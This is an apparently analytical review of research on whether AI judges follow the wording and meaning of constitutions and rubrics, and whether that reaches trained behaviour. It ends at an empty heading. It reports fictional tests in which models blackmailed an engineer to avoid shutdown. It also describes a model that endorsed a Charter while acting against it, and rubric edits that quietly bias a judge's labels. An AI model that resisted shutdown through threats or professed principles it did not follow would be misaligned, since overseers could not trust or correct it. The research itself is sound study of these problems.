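
A judge can fail this test by ignoring the text. Suppose it gives every excellent answer a 5, even when the scale is reversed so that 1 is the best grade. When the researchers convert the reversed grades back, those 5s become 1s, and the judge looks unstable although it gave the same grades each time. The mistake with the negated criterion may have a similar cause, if the judge responded to the word "summarising" but missed one of the negatives. Apparent oversensitivity to wording can therefore result from neglect of the text, so a high flip rate after a harmless edit does not show that the judge reads its instructions too closely.

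### Changing the wording and the meaning of one criterion

None of these experiments changed what the criterion required, so they cannot show whether meaning matters more than wording. Uyar, an independent researcher, designed a test to make that comparison in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*. The experiments cover only two older open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the design is better suited to testing a constitution than those of most of the larger studies.

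Uyar kept a task and two candidate answers fixed and wrote four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases, and a counterfactual version that made the other answer win. The judge saw the answers in both orders, and its probabilities were averaged. A judge has criterion fidelity on a set of four versions, which Uyar calls a family, if it picks the right answer under all of them:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\hat{y}_{f,v} = y_{f,v}\ \text{ for every version } v\,\right]$$

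Here $N$ is the number of families, $\hat{y}_{f,v}$ is the judge's choice in family $f$ under version $v$, and $y_{f,v}$ is the choice that version requires. Ordinary accuracy uses only the base version.

There were two kinds of task, with 600 test families each. In QA-Key, the criterion was an answer key to a factual question, such as the currency of a country, and the counterfactual version replaced the correct answer with a false one. In BioRubric, the candidates were two short, true biographies of the same person that differed in one fact, and the criterion gave more weight to the fact in one of them. For one woman, the base version favoured the biography that mentioned her work on happiness, and the counterfactual version favoured the one that mentioned her work on management.

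| Task and judge | Accuracy on the base version | Fidelity | Correct change after the counterfactual | Correct under both paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| QA-Key, Llama | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| BioRubric, Qwen | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| BioRubric, Llama | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

The last two columns include only families that the judge got right under the base version.

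Both judges almost always followed the answer key, even when it was false. But this task is easy, because one candidate contains the key's answer and the judge only has to match them. On BioRubric, where the judge had to weigh two true statements, accuracy was a poor guide to fidelity. Llama got nearly three quarters of the base versions right but handled all four versions correctly in only about a fifth of the families.

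Part of that gap arises because fidelity requires four correct answers rather than one. If each of Qwen's answers had been correct 78.3% of the time, independently of the others, its fidelity would have been 38%, but it was 49.8%. The last two columns are more informative. Qwen made the required change in 74.0% of families and got at least one paraphrase wrong in 10.4%, so it clearly responded to meaning more than to wording. Llama made the required change in only 42.9%, less often than a coin toss would have, and got at least one paraphrase wrong in 22.5%. Both judges failed more often when the meaning changed than when only the wording did, even though the paraphrase measure is stricter because it requires two correct answers.

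Uyar does not attribute most of these failures to judges preferring their own opinions. Llama's choice depended on the order of the biographies in 94.4% of cases. Averaging the two orders removed most of this bias, but the decision then depended on whatever small preference remained. In a manual check of 50 of Qwen's failures, Uyar classed 68% as order effects and 30% as direct failures to apply the criterion. The checking rules gave priority to order effects, so the 30% figure may be too low. Qwen's fidelity was still 21.7 points below its accuracy in the 184 families where order made no difference.

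Telling the judges more firmly to follow the criterion raised Qwen's fidelity on BioRubric from 49.8% to 67.0% but lowered Llama's from 21.7% to 13.2%, with Llama picking the first-listed biography 99.4% of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on firmer instructions to make a weak judge follow a constitution.

### Large and small changes to a safety policy

The safety-policy experiment by Weng and colleagues allows a similar comparison with more recent judges. Besides replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging sentences, using synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and other legal features. Weng and colleagues also made one small change of meaning, softening "must not" to "should avoid".

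The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, minus the percentage that changed on identical reruns. A negative figure means fewer verdicts changed than on a rerun.

| Judge | Equivalent rewrites | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Strict policy becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
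| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 6.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 31.3 |

For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, switching to a lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. For that switch, their results do not support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The records in the last column only partly overlap with those in the others, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large frontier model, came close to the ideal pattern of changing many verdicts when the policy became lenient and no more than usual when only the wording changed.

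The conclusion is more convincing for small changes of meaning. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" had about as much effect as a rewrite that kept the meaning the same. Nobody established how many verdicts should have changed, and the correct number may be small. But people drafting a constitution might argue over such a change for a long time, and there is little sign here that judges responded to the difference in meaning.

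Some rewordings had surprisingly large effects. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its rerun rate. The policy's vagueness does not fully explain these effects. If it did, judges should have been stable on cases where human labels were the same under strict and lenient standards, but equivalent rewrites measurably affected the four smaller judges' verdicts on these cases too.

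### Changing the response while the criterion stays the same

In their experiment on overstated scientific claims, Chen and colleagues instead edited the claims and left the criterion unchanged. Their harmless edits changed things like formatting or clause order.

Stability averaged 94.5% partly because the researchers set each judge's scoring threshold to keep at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. Responsiveness averaged only 31.9% at those thresholds, which is the more informative result.

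| Judge | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Verdicts changed by meaningful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 9.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.2% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.3% |

Every judge responded more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording alone, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more than half of the changes in meaning. Llama 4 Scout missed nine out of ten, yet it would have tied for first in an ordinary stability test. All the judges are fairly small models, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

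Removing a hedge such as "may" from a response changed only 21.0% of verdicts, the fewest of any edit. Softening "must not" in Weng and colleagues' policy also had a weak effect. A judge that overlooks the strength of a claim in a response might well overlook the strength of a requirement in a principle, but this is only an inference, because no experiment here made both kinds of edit with the same judge.

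The study also shows how hard it can be to edit a sentence without changing its meaning. Three people checked all 478 edits without knowing their purpose. They nearly always agreed about formatting and word order, but not about edits that made a sentence longer. One annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two usually did not. Phrases the researchers had meant as padding, such as "as is well known", turned out to assert something new. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of lengthening edit. Anyone who paraphrases a constitution will face the same problem and need people to check that the meaning is unchanged.

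### Rewording that passes validation

*When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that editing a judge's rubric can shift its preferences in a consistent direction, so the errors do not cancel out in a large training set as random errors tend to. The edits looked like natural refinements and left the judge's performance on standard benchmarks intact, but on other kinds of material they caused this shift and lowered its accuracy by up to 27.9%. Models trained on these judges' preference labels acquired the same bias.

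The 27.9% is the worst result, so it does not show what a typical edit would do. Some edits may also have subtly changed the rubric's meaning, in which case the judge may have been following the new text. Either way, the edit changed the labels enough to affect the trained model. Developers who revise a constitution and check only its average score on a familiar benchmark could miss such a change. They would do better to compare labels on their planned training data.

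### Separating meaning from wording

Wording affects AI judges in at least some cases. Still, changing the meaning of one principle may change few more labels than rewording it would. Bagaria and colleagues' medical grading experiment found low reversal rates, but it doesn't settle this question because it included no paraphrases for comparison.

To test the weaker claim, researchers should use pairs that the judge labels correctly under the original principle, and calculate

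$$G = R - W$$

where $R$ is the share of labels that change after a reversal and $W$ is the share that change after a paraphrase. A judge that reacts equally to any edit has a $G$ of zero, however many labels it changes. A perfect judge has a $G$ of 1. Ordinary inconsistency affects both terms, so it largely cancels out. In Uyar's BioRubric experiment, $G$ was at least 0.64 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama.

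The paraphrase and the reversal should also alter similar amounts of text. A reversal may change one word while a paraphrase changes the whole sentence, and a judge that reacts to the amount of rewriting would then look worse than it is at recognising meaning. Crossing the two factors avoids this:

| | One word changes | The whole sentence changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Choose the response that is less moralising." | "Prefer whichever response lectures the user less." |
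| Opposite meaning | "Choose the response that is more preachy." | "Prefer whichever response lectures the user more." |

The original principle is "Choose the response that is less preachy." If the judge follows meaning, its labels should change in the bottom row and stay the same in the top row. If it reacts to wording, more labels should change in the right column than in the left.

The experiment proposed in the previous section already includes the one-word reversal. Adding the other three versions would raise the number of calls per pair from 36 to 54, for a total of 32,400 per judge. A weaker edit, such as "where possible, choose the response that is less preachy", would also be useful on pairs where another principle favours the preachier response. People would first have to agree on which of those pairs' labels the softer wording should change, which may be the hardest part of the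 experiment.

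## Whether insensitive labels produce an insensitive model

A label audit tests only one step of training. The preference model, reinforcement learning and any other data the developer adds come between the labels and the finished assistant that people use. These can turn a small change in the labels into an obvious change in behaviour, or make a large one disappear. A constitution can also affect an assistant without going through a judge. We therefore can't assume that a judge with low sensitivity to its principles will produce an assistant with low sensitivity to them.

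If an edit to the constitution leaves every label unchanged, a preference model trained on those labels will differ only by chance from one trained on the original labels. But the preference model can change even when the flip rate is low, because it also learns from shifts in soft labels that are too small to change the preferred response.

### What a 2% change in the labels can do

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled pairs, of which 2,500 contrast a preachy refusal with a brief one. By default, the judge prefers the preachy refusal in 2,250 of these. The developer adds a principle against preachiness, and the judge changes 2,000 labels, all from the preachy refusal to the brief one. An audit of the whole set would find that only 2% of the labels had changed.

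The effect on the assistant can be estimated with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of producing response A rather than B become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting probabilities, $r$ is the preference model's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the assistant starts out equally likely to give either kind of refusal and that $\beta$ is 0.5. For comparison, the table also includes a judge that changes 2,000 labels at random across the whole set. About 50 of those changes would fall among the 2,500 relevant pairs, and a few would be in the wrong direction.

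| | Labels favouring the preachy refusal | Its lead in score | Refusals that are preachy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,250 of 2,500 | 2.2 | 98.8% |
| 2,000 changes at random | 2,210 of 2,500 | 2.0 | 98.3% |
| 2,000 changes on preachy refusals | 250 of 2,500 | −2.2 | 1.2% |

Both judges changed 2% of their labels, but only the concentrated changes had a noticeable effect. The example assumes that the preference model can recognise preachy refusals as a group and that no other pairs affect how it scores them. A preference model that is too small may not learn the distinction, as Kundu and colleagues found with their general constitution.

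An older experiment shows that concentrated changes can have this kind of effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added pairs to a reward model's training data in which the preferred response contained a list and the other did not. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, but the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise warns that reward models may amplify slight patterns in their training labels. However, lists are easy to detect, and the reward model trained on the original data was almost neutral about them. A principle that relies on a subtler quality, or that opposes a strong existing preference, would probably need more labels.

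Other data can also cancel out the effect of a judge that follows its principle. Suppose the developer in the example adds another 10,000 pairs of preachy and brief refusals, labelled by people who favoured the preachy one in 9,000 of them. Even after the judge's 2,000 changes, the combined data would favour the preachy refusal in 9,250 of 12,500 pairs. It would keep a lead of about one point, and about 89% of the assistant's refusals would still be preachy. An audit would show that the judge had followed the principle on most of the relevant pairs, but users would hardly notice any change in the refusals.

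The amount of other data matters less than what it covers. A million comparisons of maths answers might have no effect on whether the model follows a principle about preachiness, while a few thousand refusals could determine whether it does. To predict the effect of an edit, a developer would need to know how many labels changed, which situations they came from, and what the rest of the training data favours in those situations.

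### Four constitutions for a medical interview

In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) studied how different constitutions affect behaviour rather than labels. They used four copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well out of date. One played a patient, another a doctor, and a third decided when the conversation had ended. The fourth then gave the doctor up to 100 words of criticism based on a constitution, and the doctor tried again.

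The most detailed constitution, "Best Practices", came from a clinical framework for communicating with patients. "Empathetic" focused on emotional support, while "Doctor" said only that the critic was advising a doctor and should give feedback as it saw fit. In the fourth condition, the critic had no constitution. Then 215 people compared the final conversations on six aspects of communication.

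Raters preferred the Best Practices conversations for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. There was no clear difference in how well the doctors gathered or explained information. Best Practices did worse than no constitution at making sure that patients understood how to look after their health. The Doctor version was indistinguishable from no constitution on all six aspects, as one would expect if its brief instruction was redundant for this critic.

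The practical skills may have been harder to improve. Redgate and colleagues suggest that these skills require planning and an understanding of what the patient knows, while a model can appear more caring by adding a few sensitive phrases. The doctor also had a limit of 50 words per turn, so extra sympathy may have left less room for advice.

The study had many raters but only eight final conversations, one for each combination of two patients and four constitutions. The ratings show fairly well which of these conversations people preferred, but another run with the same constitution might have gone better or worse. The Best Practices text also closely matched the questions the raters were asked. Still, the study is a useful warning that a constitution can change an assistant's manner without improving everything it covers.

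This experiment resembles the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI, through which a constitution can influence the assistant even when the preference labels don't depend on it. The experiment involved no model training, and no judge compared responses.

### How a constitution can act without a judge

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. At several stages of training, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, uses the constitution to produce three kinds of data: material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and responses that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible responses. Only these rankings resemble preference labels, so an audit of preference labels would not cover the other three kinds of data.

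Written examples have an advantage over labels when none of the available responses is good. If both refusals in a pair are preachy, a judge can only pick the less preachy one, but a model that rewrites the response can give the assistant a brief refusal to imitate.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much rewriting can matter. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, using a judge to remove any in which the assistant gave in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples by their preference-model scores worked even less well, which the researchers attribute to the preference model being poor at judging behaviour in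 such situations.

They then tried a much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Misbehaviour fell to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the final rewrite.

This comparison shows that a step with no preference labels can have a large effect on behaviour, but it does not show that the constitution's wording caused the improvement. Rewriting may have made the answers better in general, and Claude was not tested rewriting them without a constitution or with a different one. The comparison is also not a fair test of rewriting against judging by constitution, because the judge in the first experiment only had to check whether the assistant had given in.

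Critique and revision can also happen while an assistant is in use. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, give a model the whole constitution and have it answer in four steps:

1. It writes a response with the constitution in its prompt.
2. It scores that response from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any score is below 3, it criticises the response.
4. It revises the response to deal with the criticism.

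No training is necessary, so an edit to the constitution can affect the next answer. The original and revised answers can later serve as training data. Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at noticing a violation than at avoiding one in their first attempt. If so, a model might fail to apply a principle when writing an answer but still apply it when checking that answer. But the method generally failed to make models abandon their safety training, so the constitution's text does not completely determine how they behave.

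In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained models to do this for constitutions they had not seen. Each training prompt included a random selection from 125 principles collected from people. The models first learned to imitate examples of critique and revision. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the first draft. On principles held out of training, the five trained models beat ordinary prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons and explicit instructions to criticise and revise in 66.8% to 86.9%.

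Changing the constitution from one prompt to the next is a sensible way to train a model to use the text, for the reason given earlier. But an AI judge also decided most of these comparisons. The researchers checked its judgments against people's and dropped the legal tests because they had trouble validating it there. Even so, high win rates could still partly reflect the judge's general preference for carefully revised answers. Having the judge compare the same answers under a different constitution would help settle this. If the trained models won almost as often, their advantage would have little to do with following the principles they were given.

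### Training on documents about the constitution

Developers can also use a constitution earlier in training, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They train the model on large numbers of documents, such as articles and stories, about the values it should have, to influence how it behaves in situations that later training does not cover.

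Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. This is the same problem as with redundant labels. A constitution that recommends ordinary decency may improve a model even if the details of its wording have no effect.

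A study led by Desiree Cho also tested midtraining on material based on Anthropic's constitution. According to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (2026), the models did better than a control model on several safety tests and were less likely to blackmail. Some of these gains lasted through later training on unrelated tasks, but others weakened when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. The presence of constitutional content mattered more than its structure. That is encouraging for anyone who wants harmless changes of presentation to have little effect, but it does not show what would happen if the content required something different.

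Testing this requires documents with opposing content. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such an experiment, although it used fictional scenarios rather than a constitution. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. Both then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding.

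The two models still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations they mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set. When the three models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. The OpenAI researchers suggest that reading about AI alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. DynaGuard similarly responded more to having a policy at all than to the particular rules in it.

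### Swapping the documents and keeping the rest

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, come closest to a swap test on trained behaviour. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a Charter, with rules about which crews were qualified and whose turn it was, and another described dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of the model GLM-4.5-Air on one set or the other, then gave both versions the same general training and the same 8,192 examples of the task.

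In all those examples, following the Charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew. Like agreement pairs, the examples therefore didn't distinguish between the two motives. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two motives required different choices. In a second version, they replaced 2% of the examples with cases where the choice matched the motive opposed to the documents.

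| Documents | Task examples | Test choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All consistent with both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the lowest price | 13% |
| Lowest price | All consistent with both motives | 92% |
| Lowest price | 2% favour the Charter | 46% |

The text clearly controlled the model's behaviour when the examples left the choice open. But 164 examples that settled the choice outweighed 190 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word). These were examples to imitate rather than preference labels, so the figures don't transfer directly to a judge. They do support the argument that a few training items can matter a great deal when only those items distinguish two motives.

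In ordinary conversation, the Charter model trained on the conflicting examples still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as the model that followed it did. A developer who asked the assistant about its principles would therefore not have found the problem.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models could learn rules from documents when the task examples never demonstrated those rules. The examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, and the models learned these fully. For the other two, Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence from 19% to 53%, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone apply them. People who write a constitution may therefore need to give examples of a new principle as well as state it clearly.

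The kind of later training also mattered. In another experiment, Charter documents increased Charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after the model imitated examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, and the main results come from a single artificial task, but they help explain why other studies disagree about whether the effects of midtraining last. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encouraged, while OpenAI's deliberately included no safety training. The effects of a text seem more likely to survive when later training supports it, although the two studies also used different documents and models.

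### What outsiders can't yet check

These results make it hard to tell from a published constitution how much its text influences the model. Anthropic has named the kinds of data it produces with the constitution, but the announcement does not give their proportions or compare models trained on different versions. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and the company promises to report such gaps. Those reports would compare a model's behaviour with what was intended, so they cannot show whether a different text would have changed that behaviour.

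The lack of detail has drawn criticism. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, which followed a discussion of the new constitution among about 15 AI safety staff and fellows, recommends greater transparency about character training, the part of training meant to give Claude its values and manner. Baines and colleagues had to base their methods on public information and expect that leading companies have better ones. *Teaching Claude Why* answers part of this criticism by explaining several methods and reporting which steps mattered, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic changed a principle and retrained the model.

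### A test from edited text to trained behaviour

To test whether insensitive labels produce an insensitive model, researchers would have to train several models from the same starting point and change only the constitution. They should pick a principle that the starting model often fails to follow, because otherwise even a successful edit might make no visible difference. They would also need to change the labels separately from the documents and written examples, or they could not tell which had caused a change in behaviour.

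| Condition | Documents and written examples | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original principle | Original principle |
| Labels only | Original principle | Reversed principle |
| Documents only | Reversed principle | Original principle |
| Both | Reversed principle | Reversed principle |
| Paraphrase | Reworded principle | Reworded principle |
| Random changes | Original principle | Original labels, with some flipped at random |

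The last condition should flip as many labels as the reversal changed in "Labels only". If the assistant changes much more in "Labels only" than in the last condition, it matters which labels change, not just how many.

Each condition needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, or 18 runs in all. If three baseline models gave preachy refusals 20%, 25% and 30% of the time, a single edited model at 32% would be weak evidence of any effect. People who do not know which model produced each response should rate the responses, because ratings from the original judge would again reflect its own preferences. The researchers should also repeat the measurements after further training on unrelated tasks, when the effect of the text may have faded.

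This is feasible with small open models. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three of them, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 11 handwritten constitutions. It trained them first on preference pairs and then on text in which the models reflected on their own character, so comparing the finished models could not isolate the effect of the labels. Results from small models may also be misleading. When Baines and colleagues tried their method on a model with 4 billion parameters, the documents had no effect on its choices at any amount they tested, although the same kind of documents strongly affected larger models.

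## Whether public authorship matters if the judge ignores the wording

If a constitution has no effect on the labels, the developer who wrote it has wasted some effort. If members of the public wrote it, they may also have been misled about their influence. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which experiments with public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot and trained a model on the result, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution, so the project is also a swap test of two whole constitutions. The models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows what a test of public influence needs.

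### How the public's statements became principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which involved 1,002 participants representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people already somewhat familiar with generative AI, because trial runs without this filter produced a lot of unusable data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers also supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, 275 statements remained.

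Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement $s$ a score for group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. If support is 98% in the larger group and 64% in the smaller one, about 86% of all participants still agree, but the score is only 0.63. The lowest score that qualified was about 0.72, so the second statement would not have qualified. The scoring therefore gave a sizeable minority something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

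The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists them beside the company's 58 principles and estimates that roughly half the ideas overlap. The public's text had more about objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

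The consensus rule probably made the public's text more redundant, because the statements nearly everyone supports, such as those in favour of honesty and respect, are also the ones a judge is most likely to follow by default. The rule excluded a statement putting the common good above individual rights, and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A judge's default is less likely to match public opinion on questions like these, but the public did not agree on an answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

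The rewording also changed what some statements required. "The AI should never provide misinformation" is an absolute rule. "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation" is a comparison based on intention, so the judge still picks a response when both are misleading.

### What changed when Anthropic swapped the constitutions

Huang and colleagues call the two models Public and Standard. Both had the same pretraining, human helpfulness data, prompts, training settings and random seeds, and only the constitution differed. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and GSM8K a test of school mathematics. For the last two rows, people chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The results are given as Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into points.

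| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points is small, since it means one model wins about 53% of the time. The paper describes the gap as only just significant. It also labels the rating "harmfulness" in one place, which leaves some doubt about which model did better.

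The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, where the public's principles on accessibility may have helped. If the nine results were independent coin tosses, there would be a 1 in 512 chance of them all favouring the Public model. But they all come from the same two models, so one chance difference in training could have affected every category. Using the same random seeds doesn't rule this out, because different labels make the two training runs diverge.

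On a survey of political opinions, the Public model's answers were, surprisingly, 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' views across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion, which probably came from the principles on impartiality. People can want a chatbot to stay out of politics while having strong opinions themselves, so following their rules made the model's answers less like theirs.

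Two of the researchers also read both constitutions and wrote prompts to make the models differ. When asked for "a very scary story about death", the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. Only the public's constitution included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said it learned continuously and became smarter with more data, while the Standard model said it could not improve over time. The public had asked for responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". If that principle caused the Public model's answer, its supporters may not have wanted this effect, since they also voted for honesty.

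These examples suggest that the text affected the Public model, but each is a single response, and the researchers chose them because they were striking. The Public model also tended to agree with the public's principles when asked about them directly. That is weak evidence about its behaviour, because the models in the shipping experiment described earlier could endorse a Charter without following it.

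### What the swap could not show

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the Public model's equal or better performance as a sign that alignment can become more democratic. The result shows that a public constitution need not make a model worse. But the two models would also have performed equally well if the judge had ignored both constitutions, or if it had followed them and they required mostly the same labels. On mathematics, no reasonable constitution is likely to make much difference.

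Anthropic also tested an existing product, Claude Instant 1.2, but this was not a model without a constitution, and its other features made the comparison unreliable. Several additions would have made the experiment more informative:

| Addition | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| A model whose judge received no principles | Which behaviour came from the judge's defaults |
| A model trained on the public's text with some harmless principles reversed | Whether the meaning of those principles affected behaviour |
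| A second training run for each constitution | How much two models differ by chance |
| A count of the labels that differed between the constitutions | Whether the text affected the judge at all |

Counting the labels would have been the easiest check. It matters because Huang and colleagues followed the original Constitutional AI procedure, including its revision stage, so the refusal to tell a scary story could have come from that stage even if the judge had ignored the principle.

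The prompts were also a problem. Both models trained on the same set, which the researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the 2023 announcement of the project, calls this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no bearing on those prompts. For example, "Choose the response that is most creative" would give even a perfectly obedient judge little help in comparing answers to a question about how to make a weapon.

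The developers also had to decide how much the principles would count. Early versions of both models were so cautious that one might apologise for its previous behaviour when a user typed "hey". The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. This was sensible, but it reduced the influence of both constitutions, and the participants had no say in it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, which is the main gap in their work. In early 2025, Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

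### The case that authorship is decorative

If an AI judge would have given the same labels under a different constitution, critics can argue that the members of the public who wrote the constitution had no influence through the labels. Similarly, if a town council prints the library's timetable before residents vote on the opening hours, their votes have no influence on the hours, even if the result happens to match the timetable.

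This charge is serious because the sponsors promised participants influence over the model. The instructions to participants described the rules as ones "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". CIP later described the project as possibly one of the first in which members of the public intentionally directed a language model's behaviour. But the public directed the model only if different instructions from them would have changed its behaviour.

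Huang and colleagues formally define alignment with public input more modestly, as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, which a model could achieve by luck. A sponsor can support a claim of consistency by pointing to a judge that already agrees with the public, but to claim that the public directed the model, the sponsor needs evidence that the written principles affected its behaviour.

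Coyne's account of human annotation, the work of labelling responses, helps explain why this difference matters. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which means the designers have reason to comply because of who the annotators are, even when the designers disagree. Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably mixes evidence and authority.

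If the public's text is evidence about what people want, a judge that already agrees with it is no cause for concern, because the survey has confirmed that the judge's defaults are acceptable. Agreement is not enough if the text has authority, because a representative body has authority over the labels only if they would also have followed a different decision. In both cases, a judge fails at its job if it keeps its default on a pair where the public clearly wanted the other response.

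Coyne also warns of "misattribution", in which a developer advertises one role for annotators but builds a process that gives them another. The developer may then appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs with people who had little control over them. Similarly, if a model trained on a public constitution gave someone dangerous advice, the developer could blame the public's rules, even though the judge's defaults had decided the labels.

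The charge is stronger for some principles than for others. Coyne recommends treating factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and political controversy as a matter of authority. On this view, little is lost if a judge ignores the principle about being "most grounded in facts" but is accurate anyway, because a vote does not settle what is true. Ignoring the principle about presenting all sides of a situation would matter more, because people reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should handle politics and the public has a good claim to decide.

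### Three replies

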